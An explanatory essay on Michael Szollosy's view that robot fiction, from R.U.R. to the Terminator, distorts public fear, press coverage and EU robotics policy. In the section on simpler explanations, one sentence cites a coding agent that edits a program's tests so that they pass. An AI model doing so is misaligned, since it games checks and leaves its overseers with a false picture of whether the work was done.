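# Michael Szollosy on how stories about robots distort public fear of AI

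## Who is Michael Szollosy, and what does he argue?

Michael Szollosy is a literary and cultural scholar who studies how novels, films and newspapers portray robots and artificial intelligence. He has worked as a research fellow at Sheffield Robotics, the robotics research group at the University of Sheffield in England. In texts published between 2015 and 2021, he argues that people fear the robots of fiction, which have very little in common with the machines in laboratories and factories. But he thinks the stories express real worries about what industry, science and large companies do to human beings, and that people who build robots or make laws about them should take those worries seriously without treating the stories as forecasts.

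### From English literature to a robotics laboratory

Szollosy comes from Canada and studied at McGill University and the University of Toronto before taking a doctorate in English literature and psychoanalytic studies at Sheffield in 2002. He then taught literature and literary theory for more than a decade and designed distance-learning courses on psychoanalysis, according to *Michael Szollosy*, his author page on the robotics news site Robohub. He turned to robots only around 2011. At Sheffield Robotics, he led the group's work on public engagement and responsible research.

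In Robohub's *Lessons from Brexit and learning to better communicate robotics research and innovation* (2016), written a month after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Szollosy recalls that his first task, set by roboticists, was to answer "Why are we afraid of robots?" Many researchers worried that their work would go the way of genetically modified crops, which opponents had nicknamed "Frankenstein foods" and which the European public largely rejected. The roboticists had a stake in the answer because they wanted the public to accept their machines. Szollosy partly shares that aim, and he offers his analysis to help designers build robots that a sceptical public will accept. But in the same post he also blames his fellow academics for promising too much in order to win grants and for overstating the dangers ahead, and he jokes about how much money a "Sheffield Centre for Robots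 Will Kill Us All" might attract.

He has also worked with real robots. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Michael Szollosy*, lists papers he wrote with engineers and psychologists from 2016 to 2020, including several on how children perceive a small humanoid robot and others on operating a robot from a distance.

His writing on fear begins with a chapter in the collection *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*. Szollosy (2015), in *Why Are We Afraid of Robots?*, proposes that we can learn little about the future of robotics from the murderous humanoid of film, but a great deal about the anxieties of the society that invented it. He developed the idea in a paper for the journal *AI & Society*, published online in February 2016 and in print in 2017. He extended it to ethics and law in two pieces from 2017. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, criticised a set of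 ethical rules that a workshop drew up in 2010 for a British research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Szollosy (2017), in *Robots, AI, and the question of 'e-persons'*, reported on a conference panel about a European proposal to give robots a legal status. In 2018 he published a chapter in a handbook on "living machines" (robots modelled on animals, or built partly from living tissue).

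Szollosy wrote the last of the main texts in January 2021 for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The essay marks the centenary of *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". Several outlets reprinted it, including the professional body Engineers Ireland and The Independent, which titled it *Why haven't our fears of robots changed in a hundred years?* It is his latest known statement on the subject and predates ChatGPT by almost two years. So when Szollosy writes about real robots, he means machines of the 2010s, such as arms in factories, helpers in hospitals and homes, and humanoids in university labs, not software that holds a conversation or does a day's programming by itself.

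### Four claims

The argument is really four claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

One of his claims is that people fear fictional robots, not real ones. In *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, Szollosy (2016) supposes that the public is unlikely to fear the robots in university labs or the AI it already deals with every day. He thinks people worry about Terminators, the near-human fugitives of *Blade Runner* and the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs that absorb other species. He presents this only as likely, and he cites no survey. His evidence is films and tabloid headlines, which show what studios and editors expect to sell and only indirectly what their audiences believe. He also grants that attitudes to robots seem to be growing warmer, or at least more mixed.

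Szollosy uses "robot" unusually broadly. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, he includes cyborgs, artificial intelligence, remotely operated machines, and technologies that exist only in the imagination. He reasons that the popular imagination does not separate these things and sees a single ill-defined "other". The headlines he collects support this. British newspapers had applied the word "Terminator" to a bionic ear and a prosthetic limb, neither of which an engineer would call a robot. The wide definition makes good sense for describing a fear, since a fear covers whatever the frightened person includes in it. It is less useful for deciding whether the fear is justified, because a robot vacuum cleaner, a military drone and a chatbot can do very different kinds of harm, and evidence that one of them is harmless is no evidence about the others.

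Szollosy next traces the frightening robot to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and then to *R.U.R.* In *Frankenstein*, a scientist seeks forbidden knowledge, and his creation escapes his control and returns to ruin him. The novelist Isaac Asimov had already named this pattern the "Frankenstein complex" in 1947. Szollosy finds it twice in *Blade Runner*. An artificial man tracks down the scientist who designed him, calls him "Father" and demands more life. Rachael, who does not know that she is artificial, has a childhood memory of a spider that spun a web outside her window all summer, until its egg hatched and a hundred young spiders ate their mother.

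He also claims that these stories mislead newspapers and lawmakers. He complains that the press illustrates almost any news about robots with a picture of the Terminator. He objects that a 2017 European Parliament resolution, which raised the idea of making advanced robots "electronic persons", was guided by Frankenstein and Asimov.

Szollosy doesn't simply advise giving the public the facts, as his first three claims alone would suggest, because his fourth claim is that the fictions tell us something true about the people who enjoy them. He combines these points most compactly in the handbook. In *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, he calls public perceptions of robots and AI, including hopeful ones, "hopelessly misinformed" because they rest far too much on science fiction. But he also finds the same fictions instructive, and refuses to treat the anxieties in them as mere inaccuracies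 to correct. He thinks the fear of robots is a new form of an old fear about the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution. He interprets hopes for robots in the same way, and takes the dream of using machines to leave the body behind as a sign of how much people dread dying.

There is no contradiction in this, because he uses the stories as evidence about two different things. About machines, he thinks, they are nearly worthless as evidence. About their audiences they are very good evidence. (A story might of course reveal its audience's worries and also happen to be right about the machine. The claim about anxiety leaves that open, and Szollosy needs separate reasons for saying that the machines are no threat.)

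Szollosy's Robohub post on Brexit shows the practical consequences of his argument most clearly. He thought that the Leave campaign had lied, and that its slogan about taking back control promised people powers they had never had. But he argues that their feeling of having lost control was real, whatever its causes. He thinks it is worth publishing immigration statistics and reassuring people that automation will create other work. But doing so while dismissing their fear, in his view, underrates the power of stories and patronises people who have good reason to doubt the future that politicians and scientists promise them. He therefore advises roboticists to promise less, to explain their work early, before a hostile story has taken hold, and to find a good story of their own. He also recommends a good soundbite, which fits a little awkwardly with his warnings about hype.

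Szollosy holds that people really do fear losing their humanity to machines and to mechanical ways of living, but he rejects the belief that they have a fixed human nature to lose. In the 2016 paper he calls every conception of the self a construction and disowns any Romantic idea of a genuine self to which people must stay faithful. He criticizes the British ethical principles on similar grounds, arguing that their drafters set out to protect a simple, uniform "human" who never existed, or whom new technology will soon make extinct.

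### *R.U.R.* as the model

Szollosy was interested in twentieth-century drama but had not come across *R.U.R.* before he began to study robots. When he read it, he found what he calls a template for every robot story since. The play, by Karel Čapek, opened in Prague on 25 January 1921, and its title stands for *Rossum's Universal Robots*. Čapek's brother Josef, a painter, coined "robot" from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* notes that the play's robots are artificial people of organic origin, which later usage would call androids. They are not robots by a strict modern definition.

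R.U.R. begins in a factory on a private island, where the director, Domin, tells the history of the firm to a visitor, Helena Glory, the daughter of the national president. Old Rossum came to the island wanting to displace God by manufacturing human life. Young Rossum, an engineer, made the process faster and turned the robots into a workforce, leaving out emotion, creativity, desire and anything else that did not help production. Helena has come on behalf of a League of Humanity to rouse the robots to revolt, but the managers explain that robots have no interest in freedom.

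Ten years pass. Human workers have risen up against the robots, and the robots' masters have responded by arming the robots. Governments have begun to use robots as soldiers, and wars have multiplied. Now the robots are in revolt. The managers believe they are safe because nobody else knows how to make robots, and they decide to increase production and make "national" robots with different colours and languages. The robots surround the factory, break in and kill everyone except Alquist, an engineer, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. In the final act, Alquist is the last human alive and is trying to rediscover how to make robots. He meets a robot Helena and a robot named Primus, sees that they love each other, and names them Adam and Eve.

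The centenary essay, as Engineers Ireland reprinted it, lists five fears that Szollosy finds in the play and in stories about robots today. He doesn't tie each one to a scene, but it is easy enough to do:

- Robots will take human jobs. Workers in the play revolt for this reason before any robot does.
- Robots will take over the world, as the uprising sets out to do.
- Robots will destroy the human race. Only Alquist survives.
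- People who do monotonous work, on an assembly line or in an office, lose what makes them human. Young Rossum designs this loss into his product, and the robots take Alquist for something close to one of themselves because of how he works.
- Rational logic will make killing more efficient and more autonomous, as it does when governments send robots to war.

A clerk can feel hollowed out by office routine in a world without robots, and Čapek's first audiences had just lived through a war of industrial killing in which people gave all the orders. The list therefore supports Szollosy's fourth claim better than a list of robot crimes would. He links the play to its decade's worries about rapid technical change, growing bureaucracy, hardening nationalism and harsher capitalism. An audience in 1921 would also have had the Russian Revolution fresh in mind, and Szollosy hears "dominate" in Domin's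 name and "businessman" in that of his colleague Busman. On that reading, the robots are workers overthrowing their owners, whom socialists would admire and capitalists would fear. He thinks the robot, once a symbol of the people who might bring the system down, now represents the system itself, as the thing that will take your job if you refuse a contract with no guaranteed hours.

It is less clear what makes the robots dangerous. Szollosy says that nearly all later stories inherit Čapek's idea that a robot is a human being with something missing. But Rossum's robots are obedient because of what they lack. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil*, which also treats *R.U.R.* as the source of the killer-robot story, considers the most telling scene to be the one in which Dr. Gall, a company scientist, blames himself for the revolt because he had changed the robots' character and made them more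 like people. Szollosy quotes a robot making a similar point: "You have to conquer and murder if you want to be people!" In the play, then, robots without humanity are perfect workers who become killers when some of it is restored. Szollosy uses both ideas, so his explanation of the fear, which treats robots as projections of human faults, has to cover machines that frighten people both by being too cold and by being too much like them.

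### The mad scientist and the ruthless company

The human characters of *R.U.R.* have had descendants as well. Old Rossum, whose name comes from the Czech word for reason, is a scientist in Frankenstein's mould, absorbed in what the play calls his "godless hocus-pocus". Young Rossum belongs to a new generation that thinks about billions and dividends. Victor Frankenstein worked alone, with no firm to multiply his mistake. Čapek added the firm, and Szollosy finds the pair again and again in later films and television:

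| Story | Scientist | Company |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Old Rossum | Rossum's Universal Robots |
| *Blade Runner* | Eldon Tyrell | the corporation behind him |
| The *Terminator* series | Miles Dyson | Cyberdyne Systems |
| *Westworld* | Robert Ford | Delos Inc. |

The division of labour stays much the same. Dyson invents a powerful microprocessor, but Cyberdyne turns it into Skynet, the computer system that wages war on humanity. Audiences keep some affection for the scientist, who is vain and reckless but wants to lift humanity up. The company has no such good intentions, and Szollosy calls it a "remorseless empathy-vacuum" and the real villain. He argues that the scientist and the company keep appearing together in these stories because the economic system that produced the pairing still exists.

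Three later examples don't show how common the pattern is, and Szollosy doesn't count how many stories fit it. He has also dated it in two ways. In the 2016 Robohub post, he described a recent shift in robot films from fear of the lone scientist, as in *Frankenstein* and *Metropolis* (1927), to mistrust of corporations, as in *Chappie* (2015), and he thought scientists might take some hope from it. Five years later, he argued that the 1921 play already presented the corporation as worse than the scientist. The later account fits the play better. It also makes distrust of companies about as old as the robot itself, which is less reassuring for laboratories that hope to sell their inventions to companies.

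## Why does he think people fear robots?

The worst villain in *R.U.R.* may be a company, but the robots do the killing, and a century later robots are the ones in the headlines. Szollosy draws on his training in psychoanalysis to explain why.

Szollosy starts from Asimov's "Frankenstein complex", a phrase that Asimov meant derisively, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Szollosy takes the complex more seriously. In Asimov's version, the danger lies in the invention, but Szollosy thinks people also fear the inventor and the traits that made the monster possible, which are his ambition and, above all, his devotion to reason and scientific method. He thinks these traits frighten people because they recognise them in themselves.

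### How a container becomes a persecutor

Szollosy explains the fear of robots as projection. Freud introduced the idea, but Szollosy relies more on later psychoanalysts, especially Melanie Klein and Wilfred Bion. Someone who cannot bear to own a feeling, such as hatred or a violent fantasy, splits it off in imagination and puts it into a "container", which may be a person, an object or an idea. They can then think of themselves as good, but they now experience the hatred as the container's hatred of them. They come to believe that they must destroy the container before it destroys them. Szollosy's everyday example is the racist who is certain that the other group is the violent one.

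He says people project all the time to manage anxiety, and he doesn't regard it as an illness. They are especially likely to fill an unknown space with fantasies, he says, because emptiness and uncertainty are worse. He thinks people projected other things they disowned onto earlier monsters: imperial brutality onto racial others, repressed sexuality onto vampires, and mindless consumption onto zombies. On this account, audiences project their own violence onto the Terminator.

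People who project too much of themselves onto something else can feel dead inside, fragmented or unreal. Psychoanalysts often describe this sense of unreality as feeling like an automaton, so people who project their feelings onto an imagined robot can end up feeling like one. Szollosy sees the deadness and fragmentation in the soulless, dismembered bodies of robot and zombie stories.

In his 2015 chapter, Szollosy added that robots frighten people because they are unsuitable containers. In Bion's theory, a good container is like a mother who takes in her baby's terror and returns it in a form the baby can stand. A robot returns nothing useful, so the anxiety grows. That was a fair description of the machines of 2015, but a chatbot answers, often soothingly. *Fear and Prompting*, a psychoanalytic paper about chatbots, still finds projection and disavowal in exchanges between users and chatbots.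 It also offers a "less persecutory" way of thinking about them, taken from the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, in which AI is neither wholly inside the self nor wholly outside it, much like a small child's blanket. If people fear responsive machines just as much as unresponsive ones, the unsuitable container can't have been an important part of the explanation.

### Reason and violence in one body

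Szollosy thinks robots are worse than other monsters because people project two usually opposed traits onto them. One is cold rationality, with the inflexible logic of reason, the efficiency of industry and the emotional detachment of science. The other is the irrational violence and wish to dominate that people have always feared in themselves. A werewolf has only the second, while a Terminator has a murderous purpose and also the patience and method to carry it out. Szollosy can therefore explain why some robots frighten people by being too cold and others by being too human.

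Szollosy's account fits the Terminator better than it fits Frankenstein's monster, the first in the line he traces. He writes that Frankenstein's descendants act from logic, without hatred or vengeance, but Shelley's creature acts almost entirely from those two motives. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) points out that the creature is not evil at first and turns to murder because nobody accepts it as a social and emotional being and Frankenstein will not give it a partner. It also learns to speak and to read poetry, as the Taipei Times recalls. Szollosy could answer that in the novel the scientist is cold and his creature is full of rage, and that later storytellers combined the two in one character. That seems a better reading than the one he gives, though it would mean that the unfeeling robot was invented later than his history suggests.

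### Becoming the machine

Szollosy thinks a fear of turning into a machine underlies the fear of being killed by one. People worry that science and industry are making them empty and mechanical, or have already done so, and they would rather see this in robots than in themselves.

Szollosy traces this worry to the nineteenth century. The monsters of the first Gothic novels were the ghosts of dead aristocrats, who kept to ruined castles far from the modern city. Nineteenth-century monsters came closer. Dracula moves among city people, Frankenstein builds his creature by science, and Mr. Hyde is hidden inside a respectable doctor. The Romantics were not afraid of Frankenstein himself. Shelley's subtitle calls him "the modern Prometheus", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, and Goethe, Byron and Percy Shelley all made Prometheus a hero, a rebel who drags humanity forward. But Szollosy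 says they were ambivalent, meaning that they had strong feelings both ways. He finds a new idea in the darker side of their admiration, that people might be becoming the monsters they make.

By the time of *R.U.R.*, much more had happened to reinforce this idea. Frederick Winslow Taylor had broken factory work down into timed motions, and the Italian Futurist F. T. Marinetti was celebrating the machine in art. Marx had written about workers estranged from their labour and Freud about divided minds, and then the First World War had mechanised killing. Szollosy reads Čapek's robots, which are human beings with something left out, as a picture of what all this seemed to be doing to people.

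Some people may find the prospect of becoming more like a machine attractive. *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, suggests that AI now relieves people of the burden of deciding who they are, as religion used to do. The paper treats this relief as a temptation to resist. But if becoming a little more like a machine is restful, Szollosy's history has to explain that appeal as well as the fear.

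### Deckard and the solitary predator

Szollosy takes his clearest example from Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the source of *Blade Runner*. Rick Deckard is a bounty hunter who kills escaped androids. He is a loner who, in Szollosy's summary, shoots before he asks questions. Yet Deckard believes the android is the "solitary predator". The narrator says he liked to think so because "it made his job palatable".

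Deckard goes through all the stages of projection. He hunts alone, for money, but doesn't want to see himself as a predator, so he assigns that quality to the androids. Once he sees them as the predators, killing them looks like protection, and he can keep thinking of himself as a decent man with a difficult job.

The rest of the novel supports Szollosy's reading more than he indicates. Luba Luft, an android opera singer whom Deckard has come to kill, suggests that he may be an android himself, since he doesn't care what happens to androids. He then works with another bounty hunter, Phil Resch, who kills so readily that Deckard decides he must be an android, but a test shows that Resch is human. Deckard begins to feel for some of the androids, which a psychoanalyst would describe as taking back his projection, and his work becomes much harder.

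Two details count against making too much of this. First, Dick's narrator gives Deckard an ordinary motive for thinking badly of androids. He kills them for a living, so his attitude probably doesn't need an unconscious mechanism to explain it. Second, Deckard believes that androids have no pity because the belief suits him, but he is partly right. Some of them show little pity late in the book, when they cut the legs off a live spider to see whether it can walk with fewer.

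### Projected hopes

People can also put good parts of themselves into containers. Szollosy gives the example of nationalism, in which people place a quality such as their resilience in a leader or symbol and feel bound to others who do the same. In a footnote, he suggests that optimism about robots may work like this, and that projection and idealisation may lie behind the enthusiasm of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He warns that positive projection "isn't necessarily a good thing" and leaves the matter for another study. He returned to it in the handbook chapter, where he traced some of these hopes to the dread of death.

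The footnote matters because it applies the theory to people who put their hopes in robots as well as to those who fear them. If a frightened newspaper reader may be seeing a disowned part of himself in a robot, so may an investor who expects the robot to save the world.

Szollosy's remedy is for people to become "more ambivalent about robots", with an informed view of both the good and the bad. The idea of ambivalence has a history in psychoanalysis. Klein thought that a baby first splits its mother into a wholly good figure and a wholly bad one, and matures a little when it can bear to both love and resent the same person. Szollosy doesn't spell this out, but his advice is similar. He finds some encouragement in the second *Terminator* film, where Arnold Schwarzenegger's machine protects the boy it might once have hunted. He also denies that his reading is hostile to science or technology,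 and quotes Asimov's remark that Faust has to face Mephistopheles but need not lose to him.

### What would count against it?

Szollosy is making a claim about what happens, mostly unconsciously, in the minds of the public, and he again supports it with stories and headlines. Philip K. Dick portrayed Deckard as a man who projects, but no novel can establish whether Dick's readers do the same when they worry about robots.

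The Terminator's human shape has possible explanations besides Szollosy's. He cites the observation that gun-carrying machines on two legs would be a very inefficient way to exterminate humanity, and concludes that film robots look like people because they represent people. But a film studio also has actors to cast and an audience that follows faces, and in the story Skynet disguises its machines as humans so that they can get close enough to kill.

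Szollosy's explanation also seems to fit almost any robot. If the robot is cold, it holds our rationality, and if it rages, it holds our violence. If it is kind, people have projected their hopes into it or have become healthily ambivalent. *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) applies a similar idea from literary studies to the fears of depending on AI, of losing control of it and of its going rogue, and finds in each an anxiety about ourselves. We learn very little about any one fear from a method that gives the same answer for all of them. Psychoanalysis also doesn't settle on a single hidden cause. Jackelén (2025), in *Freud would have called AI a 'narcissistic insult' to humanity*, proposes wounded pride. Szollosy lists several others, including the fear of death, of dissolving into a collective and of the son who returns to destroy his father, and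 he concedes that which answer people favour will depend on their theoretical leanings.

His account could be tested by comparing two groups of workers who are equally likely to lose their jobs to automation, where only one group spends its day following a script under constant measurement. If people fear robots because they fear becoming robots, the scripted workers should be more afraid of them. If both groups are equally afraid, the fear of becoming a machine adds nothing to their fear of robots.

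Projection, the mechanism Szollosy proposes, is less well supported than his theme. *Projective Anthropomorphism as a Dialogue with Ourselves* (Jones, 2021) reviews how psychologists have used the word "projection" and cites an examination of the evidence by the social psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues. They found good support for the idea that people tend to see their own traits in others, but little for Freud's idea that people do this to avoid seeing an unwelcome trait in themselves. Szollosy's explanation depends on Freud's idea, because in his account robots persecute us with a violence that we have disowned.

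Jones has her own theory, which doesn't require violence, disavowal or factories. She proposes that people have an unconscious bias, "projective anthropomorphism", towards expecting robots to be humanlike, and that it shapes myths, films and figures of speech before anyone has met a robot. Her model is the psychological test in which a patient draws a house, a tree and a person, and the drawing reveals something about the patient. It is as if humanity had been told to draw a human and had drawn an automaton. Jones traces the urge to make human figures back to ivory carvings between 35,000 and 40,000 years old, though she grants that these probably meant something quite different to their makers. She calls her suggestions speculative, and they are no easier to test than Szollosy's. But if she is right, industrial society supplied the robot's coldness and weapons, while the habit of looking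 for ourselves in the things we make is far older.

Szollosy's history is also limited geographically. Wilde (2025), in *Fear of artificial intelligence or fear of looking in the mirror?*, takes up the same question in the same journal, and specifies in the subtitle that the subject is the *Western* idea of a machine takeover. Szollosy does say that monsters belong to particular cultures, but he writes throughout about what "we" fear, and by "we" he means people who know Shelley, Čapek and many American films. If people raised on other stories, in countries that industrialised differently, fear the same machines for the same reasons, then the Romantics and the Great War explain less of that fear than he thinks.

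### Simpler explanations

Several simpler accounts explain much of the same fear. One is that people may dislike what they don't know. In the Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, Professor Nomura observes that people were once nervous about the telephone and that nobody fears it now. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, fear of AI should have been fading as people used it. Yet in October 2026 the London School of Economics still advertised a lecture with the statement that fear of AI "is everywhere".

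Fear of losing work explains the human rioters in *R.U.R.* and many headlines. Gray, Yam and colleagues organise their account in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* around replacement. Fear of losing work explains less about the Borg, who want to turn people into Borg rather than take their jobs. It also does not easily explain a pattern that Dong, Conway and colleagues (2025) note in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*. They found that fear has moved away from warehouses and call centres towards roles that people feel only humans should fill. A patient who dreads an artificial doctor is not afraid of losing her own income. Such fears seem to involve something closer to Szollosy's theme, the loss of a human quality that people value.

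A stronger alternative to projection is that people fear losing control of machines. Asimov wrote in 1981 that a machine becomes more frightening as human control over it shrinks. This explains the fear of Skynet, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, without assuming that people are disowning part of themselves. It also applies to software. *AIs as Modern Genies*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, gives the example of a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and edits the tests. A programmer can worry about that without any unconscious motive. *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, published by e-flux, reports a related suggestion by the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon that people fear robots because they only know how to treat machines as slaves. Anyone who keeps slaves has reason to expect a revolt. This is at least as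 natural a reading of *R.U.R.* as projection, since the word "robots" in the play's full title comes from the Czech for forced labour.

According to *Lemoine Syndrome*, a post on a University of Southampton blog, people who say that AI will "want" to avoid being switched off are applying to a machine the mind-reading instincts that evolution gave them for dealing with living things. The post calls this projection, too, but it is an ordinary mistake in applying a useful skill and doesn't involve repression.

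Engin Isin, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, also treats fear as a symptom but looks elsewhere for its cause. LSE's *Who's afraid of ai?*, the announcement of Isin's lecture of 20 October 2026, proposes to diagnose the fear of AI without talking anyone out of their criticisms, and to ask "what that fear already knows". Isin places AI in a long history of power and capital acting on people's senses, and uses present anxieties to identify what kind of power is at work. If someone protested against a data centre, a follower of Klein would ask what the protester had projected into the machine, while Isin would ask what the machine's owners were doing to the protester. Szollosy's later work is closer to Isin's approach. The workers in *R.U.R.* who lose their jobs to robots have not projected anything, and the company's actions are what make it, in Szollosy's words, the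 real villain.

Szollosy can answer most of these objections. He wrote in 2016 that his explanation "is not exclusive" and embraces many of the others, and he claimed only that the fear of robots is "at least in part" a fear of our own rationalist selves. A person who worries about her job and about control can still feel something when she watches the Borg that neither worry explains. He can also say that he was interpreting stories, and that people judge an interpretation by how much of the story it explains. The fear of becoming a machine does well by that standard, because it explains why so many robot stories center on whether someone is human, a question that would hardly matter if the only danger were unemployment.

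The reply supports Szollosy's reading of the theme much better than it supports projection as the mechanism. A reader can accept that *R.U.R.* and Dick's novel are about people becoming mechanical without believing that anyone has split off a violent part of the self and projected it onto a robot. And if projection is compatible with every rival explanation, fears that the rivals explain equally well are not evidence for it. To show that projection explains something the rivals don't, Szollosy would need evidence from audiences, for instance that people who most firmly deny their own aggression see the most aggression in robots.

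## Have these stories distorted press coverage, policy and public opinion?

Szollosy's claim that robot stories mislead newspapers and lawmakers is easier to check than his claims about the unconscious, because newspapers and parliaments publish what they write. His main example is the resolution on robots that the European Parliament passed in February 2017.

### What the Parliament proposed

In the *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. Under existing law, a victim could claim against a manufacturer for a defect, or against an owner or user who should have prevented the accident. MEPs were worried about robots that learn. If a care robot picks up a habit that nobody taught it and injures a patient, the patient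 may be unable to prove a defect or to find anyone who could have foreseen the injury.

MEPs listed several remedies for the Commission to consider. Producers or owners might have to buy insurance, as car owners do. A fund might compensate victims when no insurance applied, and companies that paid into it might have their liability capped. The last remedy was a special legal status, "in the long run", for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* reports that Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg MEP who drafted the text, compared this status to that of a corporation. A court can order a corporation to pay damages without assuming it has feelings.

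Kill switches appear once, in an annex, as one of thirteen recommendations in a model licence for robot designers. Most of the others concern things like privacy, testing and keeping a record of the robot's decisions.

The first recital (a statement of background that precedes the requests) mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and "the robot of Karel Čapek", and observes that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines. Asimov's laws come later, with the full wording in a footnote. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they would cause such harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two rules.

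In his centenary essay, as reprinted by Engineers Ireland, Szollosy complained that the framework "started with" Asimov's laws and cited *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein*. This is slightly inaccurate, because MEPs named Čapek but not his play, and Asimov first appears in the twentieth recital, though that recital does open the part headed "General principles".

### Three Terminators

Szollosy's best example of fiction distorting the news is the Daily Mail's coverage of the text, which the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had approved in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2. The Mail said MEPs wanted kill switches "to prevent a Terminator-style rise of the machines" and printed three pictures of the Terminator, which the MEPs had not mentioned. A reader who saw only the Mail would have thought the committee was preparing for an uprising, when it was mostly asking about insurance.

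More serious outlets also focused on the strangest proposal, personhood for robots. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called it regrettable that most reports led with personhood and neglected a proposed code of ethics for engineers. IEEE Spectrum suggested that people have more fun imagining HAL 9000 and Skynet than thinking about insurance for robots.

It is less clear that the Parliament's own literary references were to blame. They influenced how some lawyers wrote about the resolution. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), an article by three lawyers, took its title from the first recital and included a joke that one couldn't tell which century had inspired the legislator, but it went on to explain the liability rules quite soberly. The Mail didn't need the recital to bring up the Terminator, which other headline writers had already done in stories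 about a bionic ear. Even if MEPs had left out Frankenstein, the phrase "electronic persons" would probably have been enough to prompt such headlines.

### Did the fiction change the proposals?

The Parliament's drafts provide a rough test of whether these stories distorted policy. Delvaux (2016) had given the committee a bolder version, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, nine months earlier.

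| Subject | Draft of May 2016 | Resolution of February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein, the golem, Čapek | In the first recital | The same words |
| Asimov's laws | Apply to designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Apply to designers, producers and operators; self-awareness not mentioned |
| AI surpassing human intellect | Possible within a few decades, and perhaps a threat to the survival of the species | Possible in the long term |
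| Electronic persons | Would have specific rights and obligations | Would be responsible for damage; rights not mentioned |
| A basic income for everyone | Governments should seriously consider it | Dropped |

In themselves, the references to Frankenstein and Asimov seem decorative. MEPs toned down nearly everything that sounded like science fiction and added that, at least for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". They kept the first recital, which mentions Frankenstein, word for word, but they could have deleted it without rewriting any proposal. They also noted that nobody can convert Asimov's laws into machine code and concluded that the laws must be addressed to people, but no particular duty follows from this.

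Fiction can influence a lawmaker who never cites it. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for the same committee, the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans argued that it had done so here. She wrote that supporters of legal personality for robots had a "fanciful vision of the robot" taken from novels and cinema. She also argued that a company can act in law because human beings act for it. If a human being also acts for the robot, treating the robot as a legal person achieves nothing, and if nobody does, a machine without a will of its own cannot take part in legal life. She thought insurance and a compensation fund would serve victims better. MEPs kept the idea of legal personality anyway, as Out-Law News reported in *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*.

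Nevejans agrees with Szollosy about where the idea came from, but she too is guessing at motives. Delvaux's comparison with companies is a more ordinary explanation and accounts for the proposal just as well. Nevejans herself also took seriously a danger familiar from films. She warned that conscious robots might doom humanity through natural selection, and wanted strict regulation of any research that might produce them. She may have been right to, but it is hard to tell whether a legal proposal was inspired by fiction or foresight when both may describe the same event.

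In July 2017, Szollosy and Tony Prescott, the director of Sheffield Robotics, held a panel on electronic persons at a conference in Sheffield. Szollosy granted that the Parliament's report might clarify some legal questions, but argued that it repeated old and largely inaccurate ideas about both robots and people. He also argued that it used robots as "a proxy for more fundamental (and largely unspoken) debates" about being human. He thought this approach made public fear worse, however well intended it was.

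The charge fits the quarrel over electronic persons quite well. Nevejans began by asking who should compensate an injured person and ended by warning that humankind might sink to "the rank of a machine". At the panel, the computer scientist Robert Gaizauskas argued that robots could have some rights, and discussed hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across Canada before somebody destroyed it in the United States. Prescott described personhood in terms of things like reason, beliefs and relationships, none of which requires a biological body.

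The charge fits the resolution less well. MEPs openly discussed whether robots would dehumanise care and whether implants would change ideas about a healthy body. Some objections to electronic persons also have nothing to do with human nature. Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a lawyer at the European Trade Union Institute, warned the panel that making robots liable could let their designers and manufacturers escape responsibility, a point the audience kept returning to. Szollosy could point to alarming headlines, but he had no before-and-after measurements of readers' feelings to show that the headlines made fear worse.

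Ponce Del Castillo did not expect the resolution to become law. In March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), Nevejans wrote an open letter urging the Commission to reject electronic personhood, and disputed the "science fiction-based assumption" that nobody could hold people liable for what autonomous robots do. The Commission did not propose it, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the organisations that supply and use AI, and a new directive on defective products, passed the same year, treats software as a product for which a manufacturer can be liable. If science fiction did put electronic personhood on the agenda, it stayed there for about four years and did not change the law.

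### Rules without Frankenstein

Szollosy was also dissatisfied with a set of rules whose drafters had tried hard to keep fiction out. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) reprinted the five rules they had drawn up at the British workshop in 2010. They noted that science fiction and media images dominated what the public knew about robots. They rejected Asimov's laws as fictional devices that do not work in practice, and objected that the laws give orders to robots when rules should be for the people who design and use them.

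In their own rules, robots are tools and products. Designers should make them safe and lawful, and not build them mainly as weapons, except for national security. Manufacturers should not use an illusion of emotion to exploit vulnerable users. People should always be able to find out who is responsible for a robot, perhaps from a register like the one for cars.

This is close to what Szollosy asks for when he tells lawmakers to begin with the robots that exist. But he thought the drafters were wrong to start from a uniform "human", which he regards as another kind of fiction. He wanted principles that treat human beings as "plural and contingent", meaning that they differ from one another and that history and technology keep changing them.

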